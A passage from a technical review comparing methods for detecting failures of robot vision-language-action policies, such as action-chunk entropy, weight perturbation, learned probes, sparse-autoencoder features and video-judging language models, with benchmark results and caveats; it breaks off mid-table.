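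On LIBERO-Plus, STAC's area under the precision-recall curve was 1.00 for X-VLA but only 0.45 for π0.5. The score that needs less compute reached 0.96 for X-VLA and 0.75 for π0.5. STAC's near-perfect result with X-VLA in simulation didn't carry over to a real robot, where it did poorly with that policy on five of the six tasks.

### Why entropy works better than variance

A monitor can check how widely the plans sampled at a single moment spread, instead of comparing two successive plans. Variance is a poor measure of this spread when several actions are valid. Suppose a policy can pass an obstacle on either side, and 16 of 32 sampled plans put the gripper 10 cm to the left while the other 16 put it 10 cm to the right. The variance is 100 cm², although every plan is good. If the plans instead scatter evenly over a 16-cm stretch with the obstacle in the middle, the variance is only about 21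 cm². A monitor using variance would therefore rate the policy as more certain in the second case, even though some of those plans run into the obstacle.

Entropy measures how many distinct places the samples occupy, regardless of how far apart those places are. With 2 cm bins, the two tight groups fill two bins equally, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. The scattered plans fill eight bins equally, which gives 3 bits.

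Römer and colleagues turned this idea into a score, action-chunk entropy. The calculation has four steps:

1. From successful runs, find the full range of gripper positions along each axis, and set the bin width to a fixed fraction of that range.
2. At each planning step, sample a batch of action chunks from the policy, between 30 and 256 in their tests.
3. For each future moment in the chunk, sort the sampled gripper positions into three-dimensional bins and compute −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of samples in a bin.
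4. Add the results over all moments in the chunk.

Each moment gets its own histogram because a histogram over entire chunks would have too many bins and need far more samples than a graphics card can produce in time.

The score isn't blind to the number of valid options. A robot that may stack its blocks in six equally good orders has an entropy of at least 2.6 bits when it chooses among them, and calibration on successful runs has to allow for that. Römer and colleagues warn that highly varied demonstrations can raise the threshold so far that the monitor misses failures. The score also uses only the gripper's position, so a plan to close the gripper at the wrong time would leave it unchanged. (They tried adding orientation and saw no improvement.)

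### FIPER: both scores must exceed their thresholds

Römer and colleagues combined RND on embeddings with action-chunk entropy in a monitor named FIPER. FIPER sums each score over a sliding window of recent planning steps. Without the window, isolated odd images led to false alarms in most successful runs. FIPER raises an alarm only when both sums are above their thresholds at the same step, because either score can rise in a run that succeeds.

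The tests of FIPER covered three simulated and two real tasks, with 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real task for training and calibration. The table compares FIPER's rule with one that raises an alarm when either score is too high. Alarm time is the share of the maximum run length that had passed at the first alarm, averaged over detected failures.

| Rule | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Alarm time |
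|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 78% | 47% |
| Both | Constant | 59% | 13% | 73% | 45% |
| Both | Set separately for each step | 91% | 35% | 78% | 30% |
| Either | Conformal band | 98% | 82% | 58% | 8% |
| Either | Constant | 93% | 57% | 68% | 20% |
| Either | Set separately for each step | 100% | 95% | 53% | 2% |

Requiring both scores improves balanced accuracy with every type of threshold. The alternative raises alarms much earlier, after 2% of the run, but it flags 95% of successful runs and so barely distinguishes them from failures. FIPER's main result uses a threshold set separately for each step, which doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms and flags about a third of successful runs.

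At their best settings, logpZO averaged 69% balanced accuracy on the same tasks, STAC 68%, RND alone 67% and entropy alone 74%. FIPER's four-point advantage over entropy alone comes almost entirely from the real chair-pushing task, where adding RND raised balanced accuracy from 80% to 96% in a test of only 20 runs. In the three simulated tasks, with 300 to 800 test runs each, adding RND gained one point or nothing. The evidence for combining the two scores therefore comes mostly from those 20 runs.

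All the figures are somewhat optimistic, because Römer and colleagues picked, for each method, the window length and threshold type that gave the best results across the test tasks. FIPER's best windows were 25 and 50 planning steps. Runs lasted at most 38 planning steps in one task and 22 in another, so in those two tasks the 50-step window covered the whole run and never slid.

### VLA-FAIL: either score is enough

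VLA-FAIL, by contrast, raises an alarm when either the Mahalanobis distance or the inconsistency between successive plans exceeds its threshold. Seligmann and colleagues chose this rule because the two scores tended to catch different failures. Inconsistency rose when the robot made rapid, jerky movements. The Mahalanobis distance worked better when the robot kept retrying the same action or fell back on a default movement that didn't fit the scene.

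An either-or rule is practical only if each score rarely raises a false alarm by itself, because the combined false-alarm rate can't be lower than the worse of the two. FIPER's RND score flagged 55% of successful runs even at its best settings, so it is unsuitable for such a rule. On the real tasks, VLA-FAIL's false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 33% and its detection rate from 33% to 100%. The thresholds came from only 20 successful runs per task, so one unusual run could raise a threshold enough that many failures would be missed.

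On LIBERO-Plus, VLA-FAIL caught 78% to 94% of π0.5's failures, depending on the task suite, but 21% to 52% of its alarms were false. Plan inconsistency alone ranked runs better than the combination, with a higher precision-recall area for both policies (0.96 against 0.94 for X-VLA, and 0.75 against 0.72 for π0.5). The combination detected X-VLA's failures earlier than plan inconsistency alone, but not π0.5's.

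How well a signal detects failures can depend heavily on the policy. With thresholds set in the same way, the Mahalanobis distance caught all of X-VLA's failures on LIBERO-Plus but only 20% to 44% of π0.5's.

### Perturbing the policy's weights

Sampling several plans shows how much the actions vary under one fixed set of weights. Some of that variation is harmless, as with the two routes round an obstacle. Lee and Har wanted to measure how well the training data had determined what the policy should do. If the data determined it well, slightly different weights should produce nearly the same action, and perturbation-based failure detection (PFD) directly tests whether they do.

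PFD makes four altered copies of the model and keeps them unchanged throughout the run. In each copy, it adds a small random matrix to selected weight matrices in the part that processes images and language. For a weight matrix with d inputs, the added matrix is (σ/√d) A Bᵀ, where σ sets the strength and A and B are random matrices, kept narrow to save storage. At each planning step, the original model and the four copies plan from the same image and the same random starting numbers. The score is the variance of the five plans, averaged over all actions and then over the last five planning steps. The robot executes only the original model's plan.

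PFD uses variance, despite the problem shown in the two-route example. The shared starting numbers reduce this problem because all five copies will usually take the same route. But near the point where the policy switches between routes, a small change in weights could still make one copy take the other route, raising the score even when failure is no more likely.

Lee and Har compared PFD with four other scores on their LIBERO-PRO runs of π0.5. The table shows each score's mean AUROC over the four task suites for each kind of shift.

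| Score | Object positions | Surroundings | Object appearance | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering of embeddings | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| RND | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Variance of sampled plans | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| PFD | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

PFD beat the variance of sampled plans in all 12 combinations of suite and shift, which is good evidence that altering the weights provides information that resampling doesn't. The evidence that PFD beats entropy is weaker, because each won six combinations and about three quarters of PFD's total margin comes from one, the suite with displaced household objects. PFD scored 0.64 there and entropy 0.43, so neither was very useful. The entropy score was also computed from only five samples, far fewer than Römer and colleagues used.

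The ranking changed on a real robot that puts a cup in a box. Lee and Har calibrated every score on a green cup and tested on a black one. RND reached an AUROC of 0.95, PFD 0.86 and entropy 0.72. All 50 test runs used the black cup, so detecting the new colour alone could not explain RND's result. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliar input is more closely associated with failure in a single, tightly constrained task.

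PFD needs no training, but choosing σ required some failed runs. The best value for π0.5 was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real robot. The researchers found the real-robot value using 10 failures and 20 successes. At 0.3, the real-robot AUROC had already fallen to 0.40, worse than chance. A team with no failures would have to guess σ, and using the best value from simulation would probably make the monitor useless on the real robot.

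### Matching the signal to the policy

Some signals don't apply to some policies. OpenVLA-OFT always produces the same action from the same input, so its samples have no spread to measure. PFD still works there, with an AUROC of 0.96 on one LIBERO suite, although Lee and Har chose σ on that same suite. A policy that executes every chunk to its end, as π0.5 did in Lee and Har's tests, leaves no overlap between successive plans, so neither STAC nor its less compute-intensive relative can be used. Policies that emit discrete action tokens, such as the original OpenVLA, give a probability for each token, so a monitor can compute entropy without drawing extra samples.

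*How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) compared three signals computed only from the motor commands. The reversal rate is the share of commands that change direction, jerk measures how abruptly acceleration changes, and the third signal counts speed-limit violations. The three policies tested were VQ-BeT, which chooses from a learned set of discrete action codes, and ACT and Diffusion Policy, which output continuous actions. Although the title refers to vision-language-action models (VLAs), none of the three builds on a pretrained vision-language model. The figures are AUROC values.

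| Policy | Task | Reversal rate | Jerk | Speed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-BeT (discrete) | Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| ACT (continuous) | Passing a cube between two arms | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Diffusion Policy (continuous) | Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Jerk helped predict failure for the discrete policy, which moves abruptly because it jumps from one code to another. When Diffusion Policy failed, its movements were smooth and the robot often stalled. Gupta calls speed checks the most common safety mechanism in deployment code for VLAs, but they were almost useless for predicting failure in the two continuous policies. Diffusion Policy's successful runs tended to contain larger and faster movements than its failed ones.

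The reversal rate is the only one of these signals that worked for all three policies, and it takes about 13 microseconds per step to compute. But Gupta computed each signal over the complete run, so the figures measure how well it sorts finished runs, not how early it could warn of failure. All runs were simulated, with 100 per policy for the block task and 50 for the cube task. ACT was also tested on a different task from the other two policies, so the differences between its row and theirs may reflect the task as much as the policy. The pattern has not been tested on OpenVLA or flow-matching VLAs.

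The practical requirements of the signals differ as follows.

| Signal | Extra computation | Access needed | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | Two small networks per planning step, plus training | Embeddings from successful runs | Mistakes in familiar-looking scenes |
| logpZO | 0.03–0.04 s per step, plus training | Observations from successful runs | Mistakes in familiar-looking scenes |
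| Mahalanobis distance | 1–2% of planning time, together with the next signal | Last-layer features and the policy's training data | Mistakes that leave the features near their usual values |
| Single-plan consistency | See above | Planned actions that overlap | Steady movement towards the wrong goal |
| STAC | A large batch of plans per step (1.45 s for 256) | Ability to sample plans that overlap | Steady movement towards the wrong goal |
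| Action-chunk entropy | A batch of 30 or more plans per step | Ability to sample plans | Wrong actions on which the samples agree |
| PFD | One more policy evaluation per altered copy | The policy's weights, and some failures to set σ | Wrong actions that survive small weight changes |
| Reversal rate | About 13 µs per step | Motor commands only | Smooth movement towards the wrong goal |

With large policies, sampling can be too slow for real-time use. Seligmann and colleagues could not run STAC or action-chunk entropy in real time on VLAs with 32 samples, even on a fast graphics card, and had to compute the scores afterwards from recordings. PFD can run with less computation, and its average AUROC on LIBERO-PRO fell only from 0.866 to 0.852 when it used one altered copy instead of four.

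Confident wrong actions are the hardest failures for all the action-based signals to detect. If a robot picks up the wrong object without hesitation, its successive plans agree, its samples cluster tightly and its movements are smooth. Such mistakes were common in Podolinsky and colleagues' LIBERO-X runs. When Agia and colleagues chose shifts that mostly produced steady but mistaken behaviour, STAC's detection rate fell to 44%. Seligmann and colleagues report that VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which a robot stops confidently or ignores its instruction.

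PFD sometimes catches a failure of this kind. In one of Lee and Har's examples, the robot grasped a bowl correctly but carried it to where the plate had stood during training, and the score crossed its threshold before the robot put the bowl down. The weak result with displaced household objects suggests that PFD doesn't catch such failures reliably. None of these scores measures whether the action matches the instruction, which is why Agia and colleagues pair STAC with a vision-language model that is used to detect lack of progress in the video.

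## Signals learned from failed runs

A score based on a robot's actions can easily miss a failure in which the robot confidently picks up the wrong object. If the recorded runs include such mistakes, a monitor can learn what internal activity in the policy accompanies them. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small model trained to predict success or failure from numbers inside the policy, which stays unchanged. Probes differ mainly in which numbers they use and which steps of a failed run count as failure during training.

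### SAFE: one probe for many tasks

The monitor in *SAFE* uses features from the VLA's last layer, just before the policy turns them into actions. SAFE-MLP passes each step's features through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network with no memory, which returns a value between 0 and 1. The failure score is the running sum of these values, so it can exceed 1. Training pushes the score at step t towards t in failed runs and towards 0 in successful ones. SAFE-LSTM instead uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a state from one step to the next, so its score can depend on the order of events. This score stays between 0 and 1.

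Both versions need only the final outcome of each run as a label. Every step of a failed run counts as failure, including the steps before anything went wrong.

One probe can serve many tasks only if failures produce similar features inside the policy across tasks. Evidence for this similarity comes from π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5 that outputs tokens. In a two-dimensional map of its features, failed runs on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks, gathered in one region regardless of the task. But in most of those failures the robot also behaved similarly. Its actions became unstable and its arm moved out of the camera's view. When OpenVLA failed, the robot froze or shook in various positions, and the features formed many small clusters. On a real robot with more varied tasks, the map showed no clear separation.

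The table gives AUROC on tasks held out from training. π0 is the predecessor of π0.5, and SimplerEnv is a simulator that imitates two real robot set-ups.

| Policy and tests | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM | Best other score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 (cosine distance to nearest neighbours) |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 (STAC) |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 (variance of sampled gripper commands) |
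| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 (logpZO) |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.60 (Euclidean distance to nearest neighbours) |

SAFE-MLP averaged 0.78 across the four simulated settings, compared with 0.74 for cosine distance, the best single alternative. Most of that lead comes from SimplerEnv, where only one task in four was new. On the real robot, SAFE-MLP fell from 0.87 on familiar tasks to 0.64 on new ones, although it had been trained on runs from ten tasks.

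LIBERO stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so a program that only counts steps could perfectly separate successes from failures. For the LIBERO rows, *SAFE* therefore compares all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one. On SimplerEnv and the real robot, every run continues to a fixed length, so the final score also covers steps after the robot has succeeded, when telling success from failure is easier.

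At one threshold, SAFE-MLP flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures on LIBERO after the first step. The robot has done almost nothing by then, so those alarms must depend on the scene, the instruction or the policy's first plan.

### ActProbe: actions only

In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that internal features mix the policy's behaviour with the appearance of the scene, so a probe on these features overfits its training tasks. Their monitor works without access to the policy's internals, computing two numbers from each new action chunk.

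- The temporal consistency error is the mean squared difference between the old plan and the new one over the steps both cover. If the old plan has the values 1.0 and 1.2 for two shared steps and the new plan has 1.1 and 0.8, the error is (0.01 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.085. OpenVLA plans one action at a time, so for OpenVLA the monitor compares successive actions instead.
- The action chunk magnitude is the square root of the sum of all squared values in the chunk. It is large when the policy commands large movements, such as an oversized correction.

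A small LSTM takes these numbers and the fraction of the time limit that has passed as input. A numerical encoding of the instruction sets its starting state. As in SAFE, every step of a failed run counts as failure.

Huang and colleagues computed AUROC from the highest score in the first quarter of each run. On new tasks, ActProbe averaged 0.74 over four settings, compared with 0.65 for SAFE-MLP. On familiar tasks, ActProbe averaged 0.77 and SAFE-MLP 0.76 over five settings.

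Some of this performance may not come from the actions. A failed run usually lasts longer than a successful one, so its first quarter contains more steps and ends at a later time, and the probe takes time as an input. The instruction also contributes a good deal. In tests with GR00T, a VLA from the chipmaker NVIDIA, in the simulated kitchens of the RoboCasa benchmark, AUROC fell without the instruction from 0.82 to 0.63 on coffee-making tasks and from 0.83 to 0.71 on opening doors and drawers. With an instruction from an unrelated task, it fell to 0.40 on the coffee tasks. The instruction may help the probe identify which movements are normal for a task, or it may indicate how often such tasks fail.

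Training on examples of failure improves detection less than one might expect. For π0.5 in RoboCasa, the learned probe reached an AUROC of 0.72 on new tasks, while the mean squared difference between sampled plans, which requires no learning, reached 0.68. A probe trained on GR00T's runs also worked to some extent on π0.5, with AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.70 across six kinds of task.

The real-robot test is weak evidence. Huang and colleagues moved the probe from simulation to a humanoid robot without retraining it, and it classified 11 of 24 runs correctly. SAFE-MLP got 5 right, and a version of STAC that compares single plans got 1. But each run either succeeds or fails, so one of two fixed rules, always raising an alarm or never raising one, would have been right in at least 12.

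### VLA-Scope: combining shift type, actions and internal activity

Zhu and colleagues give their predictor, VLA-Scope, 53 inputs.

- Seven indicate the type of shift. Before the robot moves, a classifier assigns the first image and the instruction to one of the seven types, and it is right for 91% of shifted runs.
- Fourteen describe the actions so far. For each of the three directions of movement and three rotations, the predictor computes the average size of the commands and the average change between successive commands. It adds the average gripper command and the rate at which the gripper command switches between open and closed.
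- The last 32 summarise internal activity. At each step, OpenVLA's last layer produces a vector of 4,096 numbers at the end of the prompt. The predictor averages these vectors from step 10 to the current step, then compresses the average with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the training runs vary most.

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability of failure. The researchers train it on every step from step 10 onwards, labelling each step with the final outcome of its run. They give each run the same total weight so that long failed runs don't dominate the training.

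On held-out tasks, AUROC rose from 0.685 at step 10 to 0.768 at step 30 and 0.850 at step 60. All 1,400 runs were still under way at step 60, so the rise comes from having more information about the same runs. After step 60, successful runs begin to finish and drop out, so later figures are harder to compare. The next table shows what each group of inputs contributes at step 60.

| Inputs | AUROC at step 60 |
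|---|---|
| Shift type only | 0.674 |
| Actions only | 0.776 |
| Actions and shift type | 0.791 |
| Internal activity and shift type | 0.834 |
| All three | 0.850 |

The shift type alone does almost as well as the full predictor did at step 10. The early score therefore largely reflects how often runs fail under each kind of shift, and it becomes informative about the particular run only later. Internal activity adds more than the actions do. Among the action features, the change between successive movement commands matters most. Removing it lowers the version with actions and shift type from 0.791 to 0.706, while removing the gripper features raises that version slightly, to 0.793.

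The predicted risk is better for ranking runs than for raising alarms. At step 60, 12.5% of the successful runs had a predicted risk of at least 50%, but 50.7% had reached that level at some point by then. A monitor that raises an alarm at the first crossing would have flagged all of that 50.7%. It would also have caught 83.5% of the failed runs by step 60, for a balanced accuracy of about 66%.

### Choosing which steps to label as failure

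If a robot grasps a carrot properly and then drops it beside the bowl, SAFE labels the good grasp as failure too. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, try to find the moments that indicate failure without labeling them by hand. Their probe, an LSTM on the policy's internal features, learns from two rules.

Under the first rule, the highest score in a failed run should exceed the highest score in a successful run by a set margin. The second rule provisionally marks the start of the failure at the step where a failed run's score rises most sharply. The average score from that step on should exceed the average before it by another margin. Suppose a failed run has the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, and a successful run peaks at 0.3. The peaks differ by 0.5. The sharpest rise comes at the fourth step, and the averages are 0.17 before it and 0.75 from there on,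 a gap of 0.58. Training adjusts the probe only where a gap is smaller than its margin.

Park and colleagues report balanced accuracy up to 11.7 points higher than that of the strongest earlier classifier. The provisional onset was also close to the annotated one, and substituting the annotated onset gave comparable results, so annotating onsets would add little to this method.

A weakness of the method for early warning is that neither rule rewards a score that rises before the mistake, and the clearest sign of failure often comes afterwards, when the object is already on the table. The alarms came near the annotated onset, which may leave little time to intervene.

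Podolinsky and colleagues instead use labelled onsets to decide which steps to train on. They compared four ways of labelling a failed run and labelled every step of a successful run as success. The last column gives the results of their probe, VLA-TuG, on LIBERO-X skills absent from its training.

| Labelling | Up to 2.4 s before onset | Last 2.4 s before onset | After onset | Early-detection score |
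|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset | Failure | Failure | Left out | 39.0% |
| Onset | Success | Failure | Left out | 25.5% |
| Post-onset | Success | Failure | Failure | 17.0% |
| Whole run | Failure | Failure | Failure | 21.6% |

This score averages the early detection rate over false-alarm rates up to 40%. A monitor that flagged runs at random at the first step would get 20%, because it would flag the same share of failed runs as successful ones. The post-onset and whole-run versions are close to 20%.

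One reason to leave out the steps after onset is that they often show easily recognised signs of failure, such as a fallen object or an empty gripper. Such scenes can fill much of a failed run, so a probe can fit its training data well by recognising them, but they are absent when an early warning is needed. Labelling these steps as success would be worse, because the probe would learn to classify obvious failures as successes.

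It is less clear why the pre-onset labels beat the onset labels, which mark only the last 2.4 seconds. Many failures may begin earlier than that. If the policy has misidentified the object it should pick up, its internal activity may show this from the first image. But labelling even the first step as failure also encourages the probe to learn which scenes and instructions tend to lead to failure, which is different from detecting a mistake as it develops. Podolinsky and colleagues' comparison does not separate these explanations.

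The advantage of pre-onset labels is also limited to some tests. On new LIBERO-X tasks with familiar skills, pre-onset labels scored 40.2%, compared with 38.4% for whole-run labels. Whole-run labels did better on a mixture of π0.5's plain and occluded LIBERO-10 runs, at 52.0% against 47.9%, though both figures varied widely between splits.

### Early detection on new tasks

VLA-TuG uses features from the part of the VLA that processes images and text, at layer 18 of π0.5 and layer 16 of GR00T. It averages them separately for the external camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, and passes the result to an LSTM. The table gives early-detection scores on held-out tasks. The middle three columns are the LIBERO-X splits. Both these splits and the real robot use GR00T.

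| Monitor | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | GR00T, LIBERO-10 | New tasks | New signatures | New skills | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 47.9% | 47.4% | 40.2% | 47.0% | 39.0% | 25.8% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 34.9% | 51.2% | 40.4% | 41.2% | 30.1% | 25.1% |
| SAFE-MLP | 39.9% | 39.2% | 42.3% | 46.2% | 23.5% | 20.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 40.2% | 29.2% | 30.6% | 22.3% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| STAC | 36.4% | 17.5% | 28.0% | 28.7% | 21.5% | – |
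| ActProbe | 26.7% | 30.1% | 22.7% | 13.9% | 13.6% | – |

VLA-TuG leads most clearly on new skills, averaging 39.0% across eight held-out skills, compared with 30.1% for SAFE-LSTM. SAFE-LSTM scores higher on GR00T's LIBERO-10 runs, and both SAFE versions score slightly higher on new LIBERO-X tasks. VLA-TuG leads by less than one point on new signatures and on the real robot. It leads by about eight points on π0.5's LIBERO-10 runs, but its score there has a standard deviation of 21 points across splits.

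Labelling is not the only difference between VLA-TuG and SAFE. With whole-run labels, VLA-TuG scored 21.6% on new skills, well below the 30.1% that SAFE-LSTM reached with the same labels. Some other part of SAFE-LSTM's training therefore seems to work better for new skills, and adding pre-onset labels to it might produce a stronger monitor than either. (The two also set their alarm thresholds by different methods.)

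A monitor that does well on familiar tasks can do poorly on new ones, as the Mahalanobis distance shows. This version measures how far the current features lie from those of successful runs and subtracts their distance from those of failed runs. On familiar tasks it had the best score of any monitor, both on π0.5's LIBERO-10 runs (85.7%) and in the new-skill split (71.2%). On the held-out tasks its scores fell to 40.2% and 15.9%, and the second is worse than random flagging. One likely reason is that features depend strongly on the task. On a new skill, they may lie far from both groups, and the difference between two large distances is then a poor indicator of failure. Learned probes reduce this problem but don't solve it. VLA-TuG's score also fell in the new-skill split, by about 29 points compared with 55 for the Mahalanobis distance.

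### MIND: features with names

These probes give a number but no reason for it. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIND, a monitor that also tries to explain its output. Each value in a policy's internal activation vectors usually mixes several things, such as the position of the bowl and the next gripper command. MIND uses a sparse autoencoder to separate them, rewriting each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. For OpenVLA, each vector has 4,096 values and the set contains 16,384 directions, of which about 50 are active at once.

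The autoencoder learns by minimising ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ. Here x is the original vector, x̂ is the version rebuilt from the directions, and αᵢ is the activity of direction i. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises using many directions, and λ sets the balance between them.

Each direction is a feature. It gets a name from a fixed list, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closes next", only if that description is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, both in the runs used for naming and in separate test runs. In the same OpenVLA tests, no individual neuron qualified for a name.

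For each named feature, MIND records whether it is active, the fraction of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames in which it was active, and how often it switched on and off. A logistic model combines these numbers into a failure score. Because the score is a weighted sum, MIND can list the features that raised it most. In one failure, the features showed that the policy had selected closing the gripper but never represented the bowl as grasped.

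Such explanations can mislead. A language model that diagnosed failures from the records named the right type in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, but at its first alarm on new LIBERO-X tasks, its accuracy averaged only 20% to 26% across the types, compared with 14% for guessing.

MIND detects failures better than it predicts them. Ahmed and colleagues trained it on failed runs only from the onset of failure onward, the opposite of the approach in VLA-TuG. On π0.5's LIBERO runs, it reached an AUROC of 0.991, caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successes. The median alarm came 10 steps after onset. On OpenVLA, the median delay was 17 to 28 steps, depending on the task suite.

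A similar monitor that used all of π0.5's internal activity, rather than named features, had an AUROC of 0.988 and caught 95% of failures, with false alarms in 6% of successes and a median delay of 25 steps. The test contained only 88 successes, so the difference in false alarms between this monitor and the one with named features is about two runs. Naming the features sacrifices little accuracy, but the evidence that it improves detection is weak.

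The near-perfect AUROCs also depend on including frames from after a failure begins. In OpenVLA's failed runs, about two thirds of the frames came after onset. When the researchers scored only the opening frames of runs with another policy, LingBot-VLA, AUROC was 0.72 for pressing a bell and 0.58 for lifting a pot, where most failures came after the scored frames. On a real robot, an operator stopped each failing run about two seconds after the mistake, and the main version of MIND reached 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on the other. These tasks had only 19 and 22 runs, and the uncertainty intervals for both scores included chance.

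### Why the rankings differ between studies

The same monitors can do well in one study and poorly in another. All the results in this table come from held-out tasks.

| Study | Policy and tests | Measure | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM | ActProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | π0, LIBERO-10 | AUROC at the length of the shortest run | 0.73 | 0.71 | – |
| Huang and colleagues | π0, LIBERO-10 | AUROC in the first quarter | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
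| *SAFE* | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | AUROC at the length of the shortest run | 0.73 | 0.72 | – |
| Huang and colleagues | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | AUROC in the first quarter | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Zhu and colleagues | OpenVLA, shifted LIBERO | AUROC at step 60 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | GR00T, new LIBERO-X skills | Early-detection score | 23.5% | 30.1% | 13.6% |

The studies disagree partly because they read the score at different points in the run. For π0, the AUROC of SAFE's MLP version is 0.14 lower in the first quarter of the run than at the point where the shortest run ends. The drop can be even larger for simple distances. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, the cosine distance to nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.69 in *SAFE* but 0.42 in the first quarter in Huang and colleagues' tests. Park and colleagues use a different measure, reporting a balanced accuracy of 64% for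 the same distance on that benchmark.

Detection also depends on the kind of failure. ActProbe relies on changing plans and large corrections, so it tends to miss failures in which the policy confidently acts on the wrong object, which are common on LIBERO-X. On that benchmark, it did worse than random flagging for both new signatures and new skills.

Researchers also have to adapt other teams' monitors. Podolinsky and colleagues gave SAFE the same features as VLA-TuG, whereas the original uses last-layer features and tries several ways of combining them. They ran STAC with 10 sampled plans instead of the original 256. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA produced no overlapping plans, so ActProbe had to use the cruder comparison of successive actions. These choices are reasonable, but they can put the adapted monitors at a disadvantage, and in each study the researchers' own monitor has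 the best overall result.

The published rankings are therefore a poor guide to which monitor will work best on a new robot. Once a team has collected runs, it can train several probes and compare them on its own policy's failures, since SAFE trains in under a minute and VLA-TuG in about seven seconds.

### What a probe's success means

If a probe predicts failure on held-out runs, the policy's internal activity contains information related to failure, but some of that information may come straight from the input. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with an untrained copy of π0.5. They trained probes to recognise conditions such as which way the arm was moving or whether the hand held an object. In the part of the network that processes images and text, the probes' median AUROC was 0.87 for the untrained copy and 0.998 for the trained model. Probes on the untrained copy fell to chance only in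 the part that produces actions. A high AUROC in the image and text part may therefore reflect the camera image more than anything the policy has learned.

A good prediction also does not show that the policy uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the policy's internal activity and see whether the robot behaves differently. Ahmed and colleagues held individual features at 1.5 times their highest normal value while OpenVLA controlled a simulated robot. For 12 of 14 movements, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Raising other features or shifting the internal activity in a random direction had little effect, so OpenVLA does seem to use these features to control the robot.

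In the same experiment on π0.5, one feature reliably predicted movement in the positive x direction, but holding it high reduced the share of such steps from 36% to 6%. Ordinary probes trained on the same movements also gave the wrong direction, so the sparse autoencoder did not cause the problem. A monitor can still use such a feature, because an alarm requires only a reliable association, but using it to correct the robot would push the arm the wrong way. These tests concerned movements, so they do not show that the policy acts on any internal sign of failure.

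Under distribution shift, a probe may also detect the shift rather than the failure. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the predicted shift type alone gives an AUROC of 0.674, so a probe could reach that level without learning anything else about the run. SAFECAST, a later variant of SAFE, adds altered images and instructions to the training data to reduce this dependence. As with the plain and occluded runs, a direct check is to compare failures with successes only within the same task and type of shift. One of VLA-Scope's action features passes a simple version of this check. In 58 of the 70 combinations of task and shift, the median change between successive movement commands at step 60 was higher in failed runs than in successful ones.

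## Signals from a second model that judges progress or predicts outcomes

Scores based on actions tend to miss failures in which the robot moves steadily towards the wrong goal, and probes on the policy's internal activity often do worse on new tasks. Some monitors therefore add a second model, trained separately from the policy. In one design, a vision-language model judges from video of the run whether the task is progressing. In the other, a world model uses the current image and the robot's planned actions to predict future observations, and so estimate the plan's outcome.

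### Sentinel: judging progress from video

Agia and colleagues used the first design in Sentinel, which runs a vision-language model alongside STAC, their score for disagreement between successive plans. STAC is meant to catch erratic behaviour quickly, while the vision-language model covers runs in which the robot acts consistently but stalls or does the wrong thing. Agia and colleagues argue that a slower check is acceptable for these failures because they develop slowly and seldom need immediate intervention.

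The model receives video frames from the start of the run, at about one per second, along with a detailed task description, the elapsed time and the time limit. The prompt instructs it to write questions about the video, answer them, compare the robot's progress with the time left, and end with "ok" or "failure". It needs no training on robot runs. Agia and colleagues queried it twice per run. Sentinel raises an alarm if either of its parts does.

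The table gives detection and false-alarm rates for runs with familiar and changed objects combined.

| Task | STAC | Vision-language model | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box (simulated) | 99% / 6% | 77% / 9% | 100% / 13% |
| Covering an object with a cloth (simulated) | 12% / 7% | 85% / 7% | 88% / 11% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 80% / 10% | 90% / 0% | 100% / 10% |

In the box task, where most failures were erratic, the second model raised detection by one point and doubled the false alarms. In the cloth task, the robot typically failed by letting go of the cloth before reaching the object, without hesitating, and STAC caught almost none of these failures. The chair test had only 20 runs.

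These results depend heavily on the choice of vision-language model. Agia and colleagues gave three models from 2024 the same basic video prompt.

| Model | Box: detection / false alarms | Cloth: detection / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% / 9% | 100% / 95% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% / 45% | 100% / 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% / 65% | 79% / 16% |

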